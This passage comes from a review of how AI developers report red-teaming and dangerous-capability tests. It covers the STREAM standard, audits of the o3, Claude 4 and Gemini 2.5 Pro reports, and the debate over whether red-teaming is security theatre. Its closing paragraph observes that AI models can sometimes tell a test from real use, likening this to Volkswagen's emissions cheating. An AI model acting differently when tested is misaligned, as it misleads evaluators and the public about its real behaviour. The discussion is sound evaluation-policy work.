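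A developer that publicly answered every question on the list would reveal its testers' expertise and instructions, and how many of them came from inside and outside the organisation. But the list is a planning guide, and a company could keep all its answers in an internal file, including the answer about who will get to read the reports.

For published reports, the paper proposes a shorter minimum of four items: the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and any other evaluations of the same system. This would reveal hours and costs, but not necessarily the instructions or the number of people. The second item is the most valuable because it would require developers to define a bad result in advance. Anthropic's recent cards do not do this for their expert exercises.

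The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts help to write, spread these ideas to governments. Its first edition, in January 2025, reprinted 13 of the main questions but left out the more specific ones beneath them. For instance, it kept "Team composition" but dropped the questions about expertise, incentives and the split between insiders and outsiders, so a developer could answer that item by writing "external experts".

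The 2026 edition discusses the problem in prose instead. It warns that the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can significantly change what testers find. It adds that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when testers had limited access or resources. These are good reasons to disclose such details, but the report deliberately makes no policy recommendations.

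### STREAM

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The paper compares the standard to reporting rules in medicine, which require researchers to describe a clinical trial in enough detail for others to judge it. The first version has 28 items in six groups. Some items are alternatives, so no single test has to meet them all.

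| Group | What a report should include |
|---|---|
| Threat | The danger the test relates to, what result would confirm or rule it out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test and grading | The number and type of questions, how the grading rules were made, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Model | The exact version, the safeguards switched on, and how testers tried to get its best performance |
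| Results | Typical scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How people scored, who they were and how the developer recruited them, or a reason for having no human comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, forecasts of future performance, the time allowed for review, and any serious disagreements |

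Each item scores 1, 0.5 or 0. A report must include a set of minimum details to score 0.5, and most of the remaining details as well to score 1.

STREAM also lets developers get credit for items whose details would be dangerous to publish. The developer can show the details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report. This would suit red-teaming well, because the most sensitive material is often the attack itself, and an outsider can confirm that the attack exists without describing it.

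But the first version of the standard covers only fixed sets of questions about chemistry and biology, not red-teaming. A developer could get full marks by describing the people who graded the answers and those who set the human baseline, without describing the red-teamers. McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending the standard to other dangers, such as cyberattacks, would be fairly simple. Extending it to red-teaming would take more work, because a red team has no fixed number of questions. The standard would instead need to require developers to report the number of attempts and hours, along with the red team's instructions, which take the place of a question list.

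### Proposals from 2026

Feffer and colleagues come closest to a standard for reporting on human testers. They compare instructions on thirteen dimensions and sort the human exercises they reviewed by size, by whether people worked alone or in teams, and by expertise (experienced red-teamers, domain experts, crowd workers or the general public). A developer could fill in a form with these categories in a few minutes. The size bands are broad, with one for fewer than 100 people and another for 100 to 999, so reporting the exact number would be better.

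*AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for detailed specifications for elite red-teaming of AI companies' own defences against attacks such as the theft of model weights. Its reasons also apply to model testing. Organisations often give red teams too few resources, restrict what they may attack or have no way to make anyone fix the problems found, which can create a false sense of security. According to the agenda, no general standard for such exercises exists yet.

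*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that third parties rigorously assess companies' safety and security practices. Audits would be most useful for developers' claims that readers can't check themselves, such as how expert the testers were.

| Law or proposal | Number of testers | Expertise | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | No | No |
| EU Code, report to the AI Office | Not specifically, but asks about resources | Not specifically | Partly, as part of how the company ran the evaluation |
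| *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, full list | Yes, as internal and external members | Yes | Yes |
| *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, public minimum | Not specifically, but asks about resources | Partly, as a resource used | No |
| STREAM | Only for graders and human baselines | Only for graders and human baselines | No |
| Feffer and colleagues' categories | Yes, in broad bands | Yes | Yes |

Only the two proposals written specifically about red-teaming cover all three details, and no developer has to follow either.

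### What audits of published reports have found

Several groups have scored published documents against a checklist. The most careful of these audits, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time.

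For most tests, two of the three researchers scored every item separately and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent the results to the companies for comment. Only one person did the first scoring of the Gemini report. The paper does not report how often the scorers agreed before they met, so readers cannot tell how much the results depend on judgement. All three had also helped to write STREAM, so they knew the rules well but were testing their own standard.

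| Report | Best-reported test: items at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
| Anthropic Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Reporting also varied within a single document. For another of OpenAI's tests, the o3 report at least partly met only 8 of 22 items. Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 items, so each company could have improved its reporting a good deal by copying the others. None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or a clear statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

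Missing details can hide real changes in a model. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks a single answer. When the test's makers ran the harder version they recommend, in which the model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used, but a reader would have needed to know that this format could hide an improvement.

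Reed and colleagues left out red-teaming, so their audit shows only that developers omitted basic details even for the tests that are easiest to describe. The audited reports are also old for this field, and the researchers had the impression that reporting was improving.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, which may be partly because the index changed its indicators and added less open companies. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The total score is a poor guide to how well a company reports red-teaming, because many of the indicators cover other subjects, such as training data, computing power and how people use the models.

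*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) scored eight well-known research papers on how well they followed good scientific practice. The two on red-teaming and safety evaluation averaged zero on five of the rubric's eight measures. One person did most of the scoring, and agreement with a second scorer on a shared sample was 83%, uncorrected for chance. Two papers that were not chosen at random can't support a finding about the field, so this is only a trial of the rubric.

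None of the audits described here measures how often developers report the number, expertise and instructions of their human red-teamers. Two people could do so in a few days by scoring a year's system cards on those three items, and could publish how often their scores matched.

### The charge of security theatre

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* argues that when companies or governments present red-teaming as an answer to every worry about AI, it is "security theatre", meaning that it makes people feel safer without making them much safer. The paper bases this argument on six exercises, by Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the organisers of the DEF CON event, and on a survey of 104 research papers.

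All six exercises found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half of the public accounts included specific examples of what testers had found, and it was often hard to tell whether a developer had fixed the problems. Crowd workers had about 30 to 50 minutes for a task, while two of the expert exercises lasted six or seven months, so the amount of work described as "red-teaming" varied widely. Reports usually gave the pay of crowd workers but not the cost of experts. The paper warns that red-teaming could become "an approval-stamping process" in which a company gains credit merely for having done it.

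Two-thirds of the surveyed papers studied only harms that people define differently, such as hate speech. Far fewer concentrated on harms that nearly everyone agrees a system should never cause, such as leaking private data. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) similarly argues that testers concentrate on risks that are easy to measure, suit regulators or have caused public controversy. If so, a reporting law could worsen this by drawing effort towards whatever must be reported.

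Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, go further and argue that no amount of testing can support a guarantee of safety. They reason that even a simple program can run in too many ways to test them all, so testers try a sample and estimate how reliable the whole program is. That estimate depends on how the remaining errors are distributed, which nobody knows. The same applies to a language model, which can receive an almost unlimited range of requests. In their view, companies use displays of responsible behaviour, including red-teaming, to fill the gap between what tests can show and what the public wants to hear.

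This argument is convincing against guarantees of safety, but a test can still show that one model is harder to break than another, or that a skilled team needed seven hours instead of ten minutes, without covering every possible request. Regulators rely on limited tests of this kind for cars and medicines. The main difficulty is knowing how closely the testers resembled future attackers, which depends partly on who the testers were and what they tried.

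### Replies from practitioners

The simplest reply to the charge that red-teaming is merely theatre is that it finds real faults, some of which are then repaired. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls it "empirically effective at identifying vulnerabilities", while accepting that red teams sometimes miss them. Even *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* reports that in all six of its cases, testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A more recent example is the universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards in 2025.

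In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team replies to sceptics that it tries to imitate real attacks on whole products, which it distinguishes from scoring a model on a safety benchmark. On this view, critics who want a measurement are asking for something red-teaming is not meant to provide. This is a fair defence of red-teaming as a way to find faults, but it does not justify a company using it as evidence that few faults remain.

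Chouldechova and colleagues accept that attack success rates can be measurements, but only under conditions that many published comparisons fail to meet. They also see a contradiction in organisations continuing to extend red-teaming to new uses when many researchers have called it inherently limited.

Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks each finding, decides how urgent it is, fixes it and checks that the fix has not caused a new problem. Readers can test for this by looking for a record of repairs. Sinha and colleagues would borrow more from computer security, where testers and clients agree on written rules of engagement and follow established procedures for disclosing flaws. They cite a review in which none of 99 papers on AI red teams reported a planning stage before the attack, whereas papers on ordinary security teams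 did. Written rules would also give developers a record of the testers' instructions that they could publish.

### Whether fuller reporting would answer the charge

If a developer published who tested a model, how they tested it and what the developer then fixed, readers could better judge whether the red-teaming was serious and roughly what a result such as "no universal jailbreak" rules out. Companies that did thorough work would also benefit, because readers could distinguish them from those that made only a token effort.

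But a misleading summary can spread even when a long technical document gives the details, as happened with the figure of 1,000 hours of testing in the Fable 5 announcement. Reporting rules should therefore also cover launch announcements, at least by requiring developers who state hours of testing to name the system that testers attacked.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that red-teaming usually stops once harmful content appears, and that reports rarely compare testers with people who had only ordinary tools such as a web search. Without that comparison, even a complete report would not show how much the model adds to an attacker's abilities. A reporting standard can't replace the missing test, but it could make the gap obvious by requiring developers to say whether they had a comparison group, as STREAM does for human baselines. Some companies might then add one.

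Reporting also cannot make a developer act on bad results. The six exercises in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* would still have ended in a release if every detail had been public. Results have had more influence since then, as with the safeguards that several companies added in 2025. The best way to separate measurement from reassurance is for developers to state beforehand which results would delay a release or require new protections. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues audited did this in full.

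Finally, a complete report can still be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. The tests followed detailed public rules, but the cars' software recognised test conditions and cut emissions only then. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. AI models can now sometimes tell a test from real use too, without anyone having intended it, so a developer could report its results honestly and still mislead readers. Checking for this requires independent access to the model and the developer's records. Neither a longer system card nor the public part of the California and EU rules provides that access.
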